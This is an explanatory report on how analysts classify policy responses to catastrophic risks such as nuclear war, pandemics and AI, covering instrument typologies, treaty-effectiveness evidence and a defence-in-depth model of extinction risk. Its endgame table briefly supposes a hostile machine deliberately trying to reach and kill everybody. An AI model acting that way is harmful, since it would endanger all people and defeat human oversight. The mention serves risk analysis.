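# Taxonomies of policy responses to catastrophic technological risks, and how well they transfer between domains

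## What are analysts classifying?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Standard examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics and the misuse or failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers have proposed hundreds of measures against such risks, from treaties and inspections to vaccines and food stores. A taxonomy of policy responses sorts these measures into categories by a stated principle, such as the legal means they rely on or the stage of a disaster at which they act. Analysts have applied some categories from one field, such as nuclear arms control, to others.

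Research on these risks is a young field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) trace the term "existential risk" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002 and the wider use of "global catastrophic risk" to a volume he co-edited in 2008. They found around 10 documents on the two subjects from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, though some mention the risks only in passing.

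### Catastrophic, existential and technological risk

"Serious harm on a global scale" does not specify how much harm counts as serious. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a global catastrophic risk as one that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or roughly 800 million deaths today. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3–6% of the people then alive, would not qualify. The definition that the US Congress wrote into the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title in 2022 sets no threshold of deaths and covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

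Existential risks are the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten extinction or permanent ruin. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, include both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Congress's definition in the U.S. Code covers only extinction. The risk of a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow is therefore existential under the academic definition, but at most catastrophic under the U.S. Code.

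The broader sense suits the study of responses better, because very few measures aim only to prevent extinction. A hotline between two nuclear powers, for example, makes both small and large wars less likely. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues also read the statutory terms broadly in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government under the 2022 law. They counted lost well-being and failing institutions as well as deaths.

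Here, a technological risk is a catastrophic risk whose source is something that people build or use, such as a weapon, a laboratory organism or an AI system. This definition is wider than the "emerging technologies" in Congress's list of threats, which Willis and colleagues took to mean AI and synthetic biology. It also includes older technologies such as nuclear weapons, which are about eighty years old. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the clearest natural risks, but pandemics can be natural or technological, since one may begin in the wild, in a laboratory accident or in a deliberate attack. Rhodes and Kemp add cases in between, such as infections that resist drugs because people have overused the drugs. For many responses the distinction hardly matters, because a hospital needs the same beds whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

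### What counts as a response

In this report, a response is any policy measure meant to make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful, whether people take it before or after the catastrophe begins. This is close to what other writers call mitigation. Emergency managers use "response" more narrowly, for what happens once disaster has struck, and a well-known scheme uses it for one of three "defence layers", alongside prevention and resilience. A treaty meant to prevent a war is still a response if it fails, because the definition depends on a measure's purpose, not its success.

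Ten measures, all from the nuclear and biological domains or from preparation for their aftermath, serve as running examples:

- Inspection of civil nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium with what they find on site, so that they can detect a diversion to weapons.
- A treaty limiting strategic warheads. Rival states accept a ceiling on the number of long-range nuclear weapons that each may deploy.
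- A crisis hotline. Leaders or military staffs can ask the other side directly what is happening before they act on a false alarm.
- Coded locks on nuclear weapons. A weapon will not arm until someone enters a code, so that a thief or a rogue officer cannot use it.
- Screening of synthetic DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, and check who the customer is, before they ship.
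- Containment rules for laboratories. These set the equipment, building design and working practices that a laboratory needs before its staff may handle a given pathogen.
- Public funding of broad-spectrum vaccines. A government pays for research on vaccines that would protect against a whole family of pathogens at once.
- Wastewater surveillance for pathogens. Technicians test sewage for genetic traces of disease, which can reveal an outbreak before many patients have seen a doctor.
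- Food reserves for a global harvest failure. Governments store enough food to carry people through a period when crops fail in many regions together.
- Compulsory liability insurance for reactor operators. The law obliges whoever runs a nuclear plant to hold cover for the damage that an accident would do to others.

Insurance is the exception, because no reactor accident has yet caused harm on anything close to a global scale. But the principle that whoever creates a danger should have to pay for insurance against it could be applied to other technologies too.

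### Sorting risks and sorting responses

Some taxonomies classify risks, and others classify responses, meaning what people could do about those risks. Avin and colleagues, for example, classified risks by sorting catastrophe scenarios according to the critical systems that fail and the way the damage spreads.

A taxonomy of risks does not necessarily provide the best way to classify responses. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), whose project had already produced a taxonomy of AI risks, collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks for *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. When they had extracted measures from only four of the frameworks, they tried grouping them by stage of risk management, stage in the life of an AI system, who acts, the risk addressed, and whether a measure targets the technology or human behaviour, among other ways. A combination of the system's life cycle and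 the technical–human divide accommodated the largest proportion of measures. Grouping by risk accommodated fewer, and it would have been awkward for the full collection because four of the 13 frameworks did not link their measures to particular risks.

A more general difficulty is that one measure may bear on several risks, and some measures leave the original danger untouched. Jehn and colleagues report a complaint that early work in the field treated each hazard separately and should have divided risk further, as disaster researchers do, into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the response. Food reserves make people less vulnerable to a war or a volcanic eruption without preventing either, so they have no obvious place in a list of hazards.

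Willis and colleagues sort by both hazard and type of response. Their summary table has columns for six hazards (AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes) and rows for four types of response: reducing the likelihood of the event, disrupting the mechanisms that lead to it, reducing the severity of its effects, and enhancing response and recovery.

### Why sort responses at all?

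The most common reason for classifying responses is to find gaps. In the supervolcano column of that table, Willis and colleagues could not name a credible way to make an eruption less likely or to disrupt its causes. Under recovery from an AI catastrophe, they entered "not applicable" because they considered the pathways and outcomes too uncertain. The missing volcano measures may be physically impossible, whereas identifying the missing AI measures requires a clearer idea of what people would be recovering from. A blank is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is not enough on its own to justify spending money.

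Some gaps are easier to interpret. In a survey from about 2019, Rhodes and Kemp compare the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The chemical convention had an organisation of around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The biological convention had a support unit of three people and no system for checking that its members comply. The small staff is obvious without a taxonomy, but the comparison also shows which function is missing.

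Categories also let people compare options that are too numerous to judge one at a time. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more doubtful about feasibility with time. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. The panel was small and gave its opinions in January and February 2025, and judgements of political feasibility date quickly. The ratings also apply to whole categories, so a legislator cannot use them to judge whether a particular audit law would be better than the average one.

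Budgets also need categories, because nobody can tell whether a government spends too little on recovery until someone has decided which programmes count as recovery. *Release of existential risk policy database* announced a database that then held 257 policy ideas, and one reader suggested that it could show gaps and help advocacy groups set priorities. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the number of entries for the amount of effort. Saeri and colleagues placed 248 of their 831 measures, or 30%, under governance and oversight. But two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831, while a Californian bill supplied ten, so the shares partly reflect how finely each document's drafters divided their advice.

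The most ambitious reason to classify policy responses is to borrow measures from other fields. Saeri and colleagues note that some AI frameworks adapt measures such as incident response and system shutdown from cybersecurity and safety-critical industries. Categories that describe what each measure does can help analysts find measures that serve the same purpose in different industries.

### Three tests of a taxonomy

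If these are the reasons for sorting, analysts can check whether the categories overlap, whether they leave measures out, and whether the sorting changes a decision.

Overlapping categories are easy to find, even in careful work. Willis and colleagues' table lists experimental deflection of an asteroid, in identical words, both as a way to reduce the likelihood of an impact and as a way to disrupt the mechanism behind it. Laboratory accidents also appear in both rows for pandemics. People usually reduce the likelihood of an event by disrupting whatever leads to it, so the two rows are not based on separate principles. This doesn't matter to a reader looking for ideas, but anyone who adds up the rows to see where effort goes will count some measures twice.

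Loose terms cause a related problem. Saeri and colleagues found that their sources use "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for different actions by different actors. Two analysts using the same categories could therefore classify "red teaming" differently, and both could justify their choice.

The AI taxonomy omits few of the measures Saeri and colleagues collected. They classified 815 of the 831 (98%), which was to be expected because they had adjusted the categories over three rounds to fit measures from these same 13 documents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tested the taxonomy harder. They took 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, extracted from 6,893 of them the actions that people had taken afterwards, and sorted those actions with the same taxonomy. They had to add four categories: corrective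 and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (about 40%) belonged to the new part of the scheme.

The 40% figure probably overstates how much the old categories missed, because newspapers report lawsuits and product withdrawals more readily than changes to a company's internal procedures. Popchanovska and colleagues also extracted the actions with structured prompting, which gives a language model set instructions. Saeri and colleagues had tried language models for the same job and found that they sometimes invented, merged or dropped measures. And "avoidance and denial" is hardly a response in the sense defined above, since denying blame makes nobody safer. Even so, a taxonomy of what governments and companies do about AI needs an adequate place for law enforcement, and the scheme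 drawn up from published frameworks lacked one. This evidence doesn't concern catastrophes, but it shows how much a 98% success rate can depend on where the measures came from.

A neat taxonomy can still fail the test of helping someone make a decision. An alphabetical list of measures has no overlaps and leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Romanosky and colleagues' categories are more useful. Their panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so they advise decision-makers to concentrate on the more promising categories that can go ahead without the federal government. A state legislator could act on that advice, but a diplomat would get much less from it, because a taxonomy's usefulness depends on who is deciding. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argue that the best way to categorise risks depends partly on the purpose.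 A scheme that helps researchers trace how systems fail may be a poor one for warning ministers, for whom other authors prefer colour codes based on severity and probability.

### Two kinds of transfer

Borrowing from another domain (another technology or hazard) can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Category transfer succeeds when analysts can use a category made for one domain to classify measures in another. Measure transfer succeeds when a measure that works in one domain also works in another.

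Willis and colleagues' category for reducing the likelihood of a catastrophe is a simple example of a category that transfers between domains. It includes both cutting the number of nuclear weapons and developing safe AI systems, even though dismantling warheads does not make an AI system safe.

Food reserves are a case of measure transfer. Grain that a government stores against a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would feed people just as well after a supervolcanic eruption. Rhodes and Kemp point out that large asteroid impacts, such eruptions and nuclear winter would do similar damage through cooling. Because the reserves make up for failed harvests, the cause of the cooling matters little. A measure meant to reduce several catastrophic risks at once is called an all-hazards measure.

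Category transfer is easy because a broad enough category can cover almost anything. Measure transfer depends on how the measure works and whether the new domain has the conditions it requires. Inspectors, for example, need something they can find and count. An analyst who applies the category "inspection" to a new domain and finds no measures that fit it may have found a real gap, but someone still has to show that inspectors could do anything useful there.

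## What kinds of policy instrument are there?

A policy instrument is the means by which a government acts, such as a rule, a payment, a public warning or a new agency. Sorting responses by instrument is attractive because the categories don't depend on the hazard. For example, a subsidy can pay for vaccines or for safer reactors. Political scientists designed the best-known schemes to classify ordinary policy, in fields such as education and energy.

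### Resources and degrees of force

In 1983 the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted policy instruments by the resource a government draws on. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, lists four of these resources. Nodality is a government's position at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is its official power to command or prohibit, treasure is its money and other exchangeable goods, and organisation is its stock of people and skills. A health ministry that advises people to stay at home during an epidemic uses nodality. It uses authority if it orders them to, treasure if it pays them to, and organisation if it sends its own nurses to their homes.

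Capano and Engeli explain in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* that Hood also separated instruments that gather information about society ("detectors") from instruments that influence it ("effectors"). Each of the four resources can be used in either way, which gives eight categories. The distinction is useful for catastrophic risk because much of the work is finding out what is happening. For example, staff who test sewage for pathogens are detectors, and staff who vaccinate people are effectors.

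In 1998, Evert Vedung sorted policy instruments into three classes by how much force a government applies. Governments use regulation to command people, economic means to reward or charge them, and information to try to persuade them. These classes are often nicknamed sticks, carrots and sermons. Force also varies within a class; a ban is more coercive than a licence, for example, although both are regulation.

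Hood's scheme is useful for asking what a government needs in order to act, and Vedung's for asking how the government expects people to react. Neither produces tidy categories. A tax, for example, uses both authority and treasure. Capano and Engeli also found that scholars classify the same instrument differently. Vedung treats a tariff as an economic instrument and a sanction as regulation, whereas Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram, whose scheme starts from assumptions about behaviour, treat the tariff as authority and the sanction as an incentive. A duty to report can help an organisation learn from its mistakes or, if the reports are public, can be used to shame it.

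Inventories of policy instruments also vary in detail. A table in Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* compares inventories with 24, 25 and 62 sub-categories. Capano and Engeli see no agreement on which scheme to use after forty years of debate. They recommend choosing an existing scheme that fits the comparison at hand rather than inventing another.

### A plainer version for catastrophic risk

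A simpler grouping for catastrophic risk divides policies into regulation, international agreements, research funding, and institutional measures, which create new bodies or give existing ones new duties. It puts agreements between states in a separate category, which is sensible for dangers that cross borders. The table shows one way to classify the ten running examples under all three schemes.

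| Measure | Hood's main resource | Vedung's class | Four-part version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspection | Authority and organisation | Regulation, for plant operators | International agreement and institution |
| Treaty limiting warheads | Authority | No clear place | International agreement |
| Crisis hotline | Nodality | No clear place | International agreement |
| Coded locks on weapons | Organisation | No clear place | No clear place |
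| DNA order screening | Authority, if the law requires it | Regulation, if the law requires it | Regulation |
| Laboratory containment rules | Authority | Regulation | Regulation |
| Vaccine research funding | Treasure | Economic means | Research funding |
| Wastewater surveillance | Organisation | No clear place | Institutional measure |
| Food reserves | Treasure | No clear place | No clear place |
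| Compulsory reactor insurance | Authority | Regulation | Regulation |

Half of the measures have no clear place in Vedung's scheme, because his classes describe how a government influences the people it governs. A state that puts locks on its own warheads or fills its own granaries isn't trying to persuade, pay or command anyone outside the government, and rival states that sign an arms treaty don't govern each other.

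Hood's scheme works better here, since his "treasure" includes grain as well as cash. But Capano and Engeli point out that it leaves little room for instruments that companies or professional bodies design for themselves. Voluntary screening of orders by DNA companies would be an example. The four-part version has an obvious place for treaties, but not for things that governments buy, build or store. Its categories are also likely to overlap, because their labels follow different principles. "Research funding" names a resource and a purpose, "international agreement" names the parties, and "institutional measure" names what the measure creates.

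### Posner's proposals

The American legal scholar and economist Richard Posner drew on most of these instruments in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that governments should use cost-benefit analysis to decide how to respond to possible disasters such as runaway global warming and asteroid impacts. He proposed institutional reform, fiscal tools, regulation and policing, and he also wanted closer international cooperation and lawyers who understand more science. His proposal for a US federal board that would review dangerous research and could forbid it best shows his reasoning.

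Such a board would have to estimate an expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has a one in ten million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 800 deaths a year. If the government counts each death as a loss of $5 million, the total is $4 billion a year, which could exceed the value of a big research programme. The board should forbid the experiment unless its benefits are larger than that or a cheap precaution would remove the danger.

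The weak point is the probability estimate. If the chance is one in ten billion, the expected loss falls to $4 million a year and the same experiment may pass easily. An unprecedented event has no past cases from which to estimate its probability, so experts could well disagree by a factor of a thousand.

Posner's partial answer, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, is to divide what a government spends each year on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is roughly the probability at which the spending would break even if it removed the whole risk. With the figures above, a government that spends $4 million a year is acting as though the chance were one in ten billion. Scientists may be confident that this is far too low even if they can't estimate the true probability.

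People also disagree about the size of the loss. The calculation above counts only people who are alive now. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, argues that extinction would also deprive humanity of a future that might last a million years or more. Counting even a small fraction of those future lives makes the loss so large that the board would have to forbid almost anything that could conceivably cause extinction. Much of the board's verdict would then depend on a moral choice its members had to make before they calculated anything, though that is no reason to ignore future people.

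The board belongs in two of the four groups, because it is a new institution and its power to forbid research is regulation. It would have no power over laboratories abroad, and a researcher might move to one. The Global Priorities Project points out that countries also tend to spend too little on reducing the risk of a global disaster, because every country benefits when one of them reduces it. Both problems are reasons to back up a national regulator with an international agreement.

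### Where the international instruments are

Rhodes and Kemp set out to map the international arrangements for every major catastrophic risk. They covered eight hazards, largely following a 2018 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. For each hazard they drew the "regime complex", the set of institutions that deal with the same international problem, and then listed what the institutions cover, what they leave out and what needs attention.

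The maps include expert networks, companies and campaign groups as well as treaties, because some fields have little other governance. They are meant to be representative, not exhaustive, and the selection varies by hazard. For example, they cover bilateral agreements more fully for nuclear war and expert communities more fully for volcanoes. The maps therefore show what kind of governance each hazard has, but the number of boxes isn't a reliable way to compare hazards.

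Rhodes and Kemp found dense clusters of dedicated instruments in three fields: nuclear war, climate change, and pandemics combined with biological and chemical warfare. They found more gaps than effective policy for catastrophic uses of AI, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, unknown risks and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space). Their map describes policy as of 2019, and the part on AI is probably the most out of date.

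A list of treaties can make a field look more regulated than it is. Many agreements might apply to solar geoengineering, but Rhodes and Kemp found that none was written for it. A 1976 convention bans hostile and military modification of the environment, but most uses of geoengineering would be civilian. In 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted something close to a moratorium on large-scale projects, but it isn't binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, does not belong to the convention.

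Their doubts about the dense fields matter more here, because those fields have plenty of instruments and still have serious problems. The climate treaties had a scientific panel to advise them and a fund that had committed $5.2 billion to 111 projects. Yet the median projections that Rhodes and Kemp cite put warming by 2100 at roughly 2.6 to 3.5°C, well above the Paris Agreement's target of 1.5 to 2°C. They blame weak compliance mechanisms, an unproven method for raising national pledges, and long-lived infrastructure that commits countries to high emissions. The main treaties also had no procedure for reacting quickly if the climate approached a tipping point.

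Nuclear agreements had helped to cut arsenals, but not by enough to make a nuclear winter unlikely after an all-out war. They also contained very little about coping with the aftermath. Coverage of biological risks was broad, but many countries lacked the capacity to contain an outbreak, whatever its origin.

The instruments may still have been useful. Governments negotiate most about problems that are dangerous and hard to solve, so a dense cluster of instruments may reflect how hard the problem is. A fair test would compare the world with one in which the treaties did not exist.

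Rhodes and Kemp call the governance of asteroid risk minimal, but judge that it seems to work well for technical and preventive tasks, such as tracking objects and coordinating research on deflecting them. One reason may be that asteroid defence needs less cooperation than avoiding nuclear war. The Global Priorities Project notes that a single powerful actor might divert an asteroid, whereas avoiding nuclear war requires most or all nations to cooperate.

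The clearest success on the map is the protection of the ozone layer. Use of the chemicals that damage it has fallen, and satellite data suggested that the ozone hole was beginning to shrink. Rhodes and Kemp give most of the credit to the 1987 Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to its enforcement mechanism. Manufacturers also found substitutes, which made compliance cheaper, so the case doesn't show how much enforcement achieved alone.

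### Do treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides broader evidence on enforcement through a statistical review of research on whether treaties work. Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. Only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail for the team to combine them, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

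The studies measured very different outcomes, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic to put them on one scale. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A high score may therefore reflect a very precise study instead of a very large effect.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their negotiators intended, but the review found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, qualifies this finding by saying that many of these treaties either did not work or lacked enough rigorous studies to show that they did, which is a weaker claim than the review's title makes.

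Some results were not what the treaty's subject would suggest. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face little penalty for ignoring them.

The team then compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defined enforcement as the prospect that a court, committee or other legal authority would impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*,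 the protocol for the review, lists comparisons by policy domain and by enforcement among the planned analyses, so the team did not choose these two comparisons after seeing the data.

The finding about oversight and transparency looks discouraging for nuclear and biological risks, where inspection is prominent. Inspection still matters, because no committee can punish a violation that nobody has detected. Treaties with and without penalties also differ in other ways. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case enforcement would be correlated with success but cause little of it.

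Security was one of the review's six domains, but the team included only treaties among more than two countries. This excludes bilateral limits on American and Russian strategic warheads, which are among the most important instruments against nuclear war. The result on enforcement pools the five domains other than trade, so it doesn't establish that penalties improve security treaties in particular. The protocol, which started from an interest in health, doesn't include security among its examples of policy domains. No study can count the nuclear wars that a treaty averted, so researchers have to measure something more frequent, such as the spread of weapons, and hope that it tracks the risk.

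Even that is hard for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Ideally, researchers would compare members with non-members after membership had been assigned at random. But governments choose whether to join, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, and some that joined willingly had no interest in the weapons anyway. A companion article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, reports the sceptics' view that the treaty merely attracts such countries and, without real enforcement, cannot hold back the others. It concludes that the true effect will probably never be certain, but that the weight of evidence suggests the treaty has helped. That is compatible with the review by Hoffman and colleagues, because an average across a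 whole domain can obscure the effect of a single treaty that works.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums were associated with larger effects, possibly because like-minded countries water down the text less. This is more encouraging for nuclear arsenals, which only a handful of states hold, than for dangerous pathogens, which people can handle in almost any country. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than at ratification, and none when the treaty came into force. The team take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour, but the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign once they had already decided to change.

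So knowing that an instrument is a treaty does little to predict its result. The treaty's subject and penalties are somewhat better predictors, though the evidence is thinnest for the treaties that matter most to catastrophic risk. The review also doesn't compare treaties with domestic regulation, research funding or new institutions, so it can't show which of the four groups works best.

### What an instrument label leaves out

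Policy instruments are hard to classify partly because a treaty often contains several of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, establishes an organisation to carry out inspections, and provides for assistance to members after an attack. The climate treaties combine national commitments with a fund. Classifying each treaty as an "international agreement" obscures the rules, money and institutions it contains. Classifying every component separately is more accurate, but it makes one negotiated bargain look like several independent measures, when governments may have accepted the rules only because of the money.

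People who start from a goal also tend to end up with a bundle of different instruments. The Global Priorities Project began with more than 100 proposals from three workshops and selected three with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. One of the three was to build international support for reducing existential risk. As ways to do this, the project considered declarations, reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and a new UN office. These instruments have little in common, but they are alternative or complementary ways to reach the same goal.

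A more serious problem, which affects even measures that use a single instrument, is that the same instrument can reduce a risk or increase it. Research funding, for example, can support a broad-spectrum vaccine meant to make a pandemic less harmful, or experiments that alter a pathogen to see whether it becomes more dangerous. The Global Priorities Project mentions experiments that produced bird flu capable of spreading between people. Supporters of such work may hope that it will improve surveillance or vaccines, but the altered pathogen could start a pandemic if it escaped or if others copied it.

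Regulation is just as varied. Containment rules make it less likely that a pathogen will leave a laboratory, while compulsory insurance mainly ensures that victims of a reactor accident receive compensation. To compare these measures, a minister would need to know where each one interrupts the path from a hazard to mass death.

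## At what stage of a catastrophe does a measure act?

Containment rules, wastewater surveillance and food reserves act at different points on the path from a laboratory accident to mass death. Emergency managers have long sorted their work by stage, and researchers who study human extinction have developed their own version.

### The emergency-management cycle

Emergency managers usually divide their work into four phases. Mitigation limits the damage a hazard can do, for example through stronger buildings. Preparedness covers plans, training and supplies arranged in advance. Response is rescue and relief around the time of the disaster, and recovery restores living conditions afterwards. The trade publisher TechTarget credits these labels to the National Governors' Association's *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a guide for US state governors.

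The idea that disasters have phases is older than the labels for those phases. *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle* (Coetzee and Van Niekerk, 2012) traces it to Samuel Prince's 1920 study of Halifax, Canada, after a ship collision in the harbour caused a massive explosion. Prince described periods of emergency, transition and rehabilitation. In 1975, researchers at the University of Bradford drew one of the first versions as a cycle with six phases.

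In practice the phases overlap. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency now uses five areas and accepts that they run into one another. The United Nations' 2016 disaster terminology also concedes that response has no clear boundary with recovery, because temporary housing may serve both. *Stop going around in circles* (Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk, 2021) makes the more basic objection that the cycle begins with a disaster and leads to another, as if no amount of mitigation could prevent it. Extinction poses the reverse problem, since nobody would be left to recover or to prepare for the next disaster.

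### Three defence layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a path with an end instead of a cycle. Something starts a catastrophe, the catastrophe grows to a global scale, and the global catastrophe then kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover. A defence layer can block each step:

- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts.
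- The response layer makes it less likely that a catastrophe becomes global.
- Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

This scheme classifies a measure by the step it blocks, not by when people carry it out. An emergency manager would file a ten-year-old stockpile of masks under preparedness, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put it in the response layer because its purpose is to stop an outbreak from spreading. They also use "resilience" more narrowly than the United Nations, whose definition applies to a single town as well as to the whole species.

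Engineers use the phrase "defence in depth" for several independent barriers against the same failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists similar ideas in other fields, such as the "Swiss cheese model" in aviation and the "web of prevention" in biosecurity. Unlike most engineered barriers, the layers against extinction act in sequence, each starting only after the one before it has failed to prevent a great deal of harm.

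### How risks get through the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify every extinction risk by how it gets past each of three layers of defence. They call these classifications origin, scaling and endgame.

| Layer | Class of risk | How it gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (origin) | Natural | Nobody causes it | Asteroid strike |
| | Unseen | A few people cause harm they did not foresee | Physics experiment with an unknown danger |
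| | Accident | A few people foresee the harm but do not intend it | Engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory |
| | Malicious | A few people intend the harm | Extreme terrorism |
| | Latent | Many people cause harm they did not foresee | Burning fossil fuels, if the climate proves unexpectedly sensitive |
| | Commons | Many people know of the harm but fail to coordinate | Failure to act together on global warming |
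| | Conflict | Many people do deliberate harm, often as a means to something else | War |
| Response layer (scaling) | Large | The damage is already global when people can first react | Asteroid strike |
| | Leverage | The damage grows enormously in a few steps | Nuclear war |
| | Cascading | The damage grows in many moderate steps | Epidemic |
| Resilience (endgame) | Ubiquity | The harm is everywhere that people could be | Deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
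| | Vector | People carry the harm with them | Pandemic with a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | Hostile group or machine |
| | Habitat | The environment no longer supports human life | Dust that stops crops growing for years |
| | Capability | Survivors lose an ability they need in the long run | Collapse of civilisation without recovery |

The line between "few" and "many" people lies somewhere around a hundred thousand to a million. It doesn't need to be more precise because most plausible risks involve either far fewer people, such as a company or a military unit, or far more, such as the population of a major power.

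The same weapons can lead to extinction by different routes, which a list of hazards would put under one heading. A false alarm might trigger a nuclear war and then a nuclear winter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as an accident that spreads by leverage and ends as a habitat risk. A conventional proxy war might instead escalate until civilisation collapsed for good, which they class as a conflict that also spreads by leverage but ends as a capability risk. Better early-warning systems would help mainly with the false alarm. Stored food would matter most after a nuclear winter, whereas survivors of a collapse might have more need of the knowledge to rebuild industry.

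### An engineered virus

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus, which grows into a pandemic and eventually kills everyone. This risk is malicious in origin, cascading in scaling, and a vector risk in its endgame.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest combating extremism and restricting access to dangerous information to prevent the deliberate release of a pathogen. Screening synthetic DNA orders has the same purpose. All three measures have to work before the release.

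The response layer depends on speed. If cases double every five days, a thirty-day delay in noticing an outbreak lets it grow 64-fold. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend early detection, standing capacity to act as soon as a warning comes, and plans that the catastrophe itself can't disable. Their example of a bad plan is a plan for power cuts that is stored only on a computer. A pandemic plan that relied on unprotected nurses would have the same weakness. "Delay, detect and defend", a scheme specific to biology, contains much of the same advice.

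To get past the resilience layer, the virus would have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a shelter. Experts disagree about whether to build more shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Karim Jebari, who proposes permanently occupied, self-sufficient underground refuges, and Nick Beckstead, who doubts that these would add much, because some people already live out of reach. Beckstead's doubt does not imply that isolation fails.

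Now suppose that a laboratory worker releases the same virus by accident. Containment rules become relevant instead of counter-terrorism, but surveillance and shelters work much as before. Measures in the later layers may transfer more easily between causes because they act on the spread of the harm or on its effects.

But the cause can still matter at later stages. Terrorists who wanted to kill everyone could release the virus in many cities at once, or try to get it into the shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone trying to reach everybody can anticipate survivors' plans, so a risk that began with malice may be harder to stop at every stage.

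### Multiplying the probabilities

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction over some period, such as the years until 2100, as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. With invented values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05,

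p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three halves the total to 0.0005.

For this reason they advise planners to compare relative changes, and to ask which probability can be halved the most times. Equal absolute changes can have very different effects. Lowering g by 0.04, from 0.2 to 0.16, reduces p only to 0.0008, while lowering e by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.01, reduces p to 0.0002.

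The values of g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. The 0.2 is the chance that an outbreak becomes a pandemic after somebody has managed to engineer and release the virus, and such a virus is probably worse than most. The 0.05 applies only to pandemics that health services have already failed to stop. Many of these will involve a virus with a long incubation period, which lets it spread before anyone notices and helps it reach remote places. Estimating g and e from typical outbreaks would therefore make both too low.

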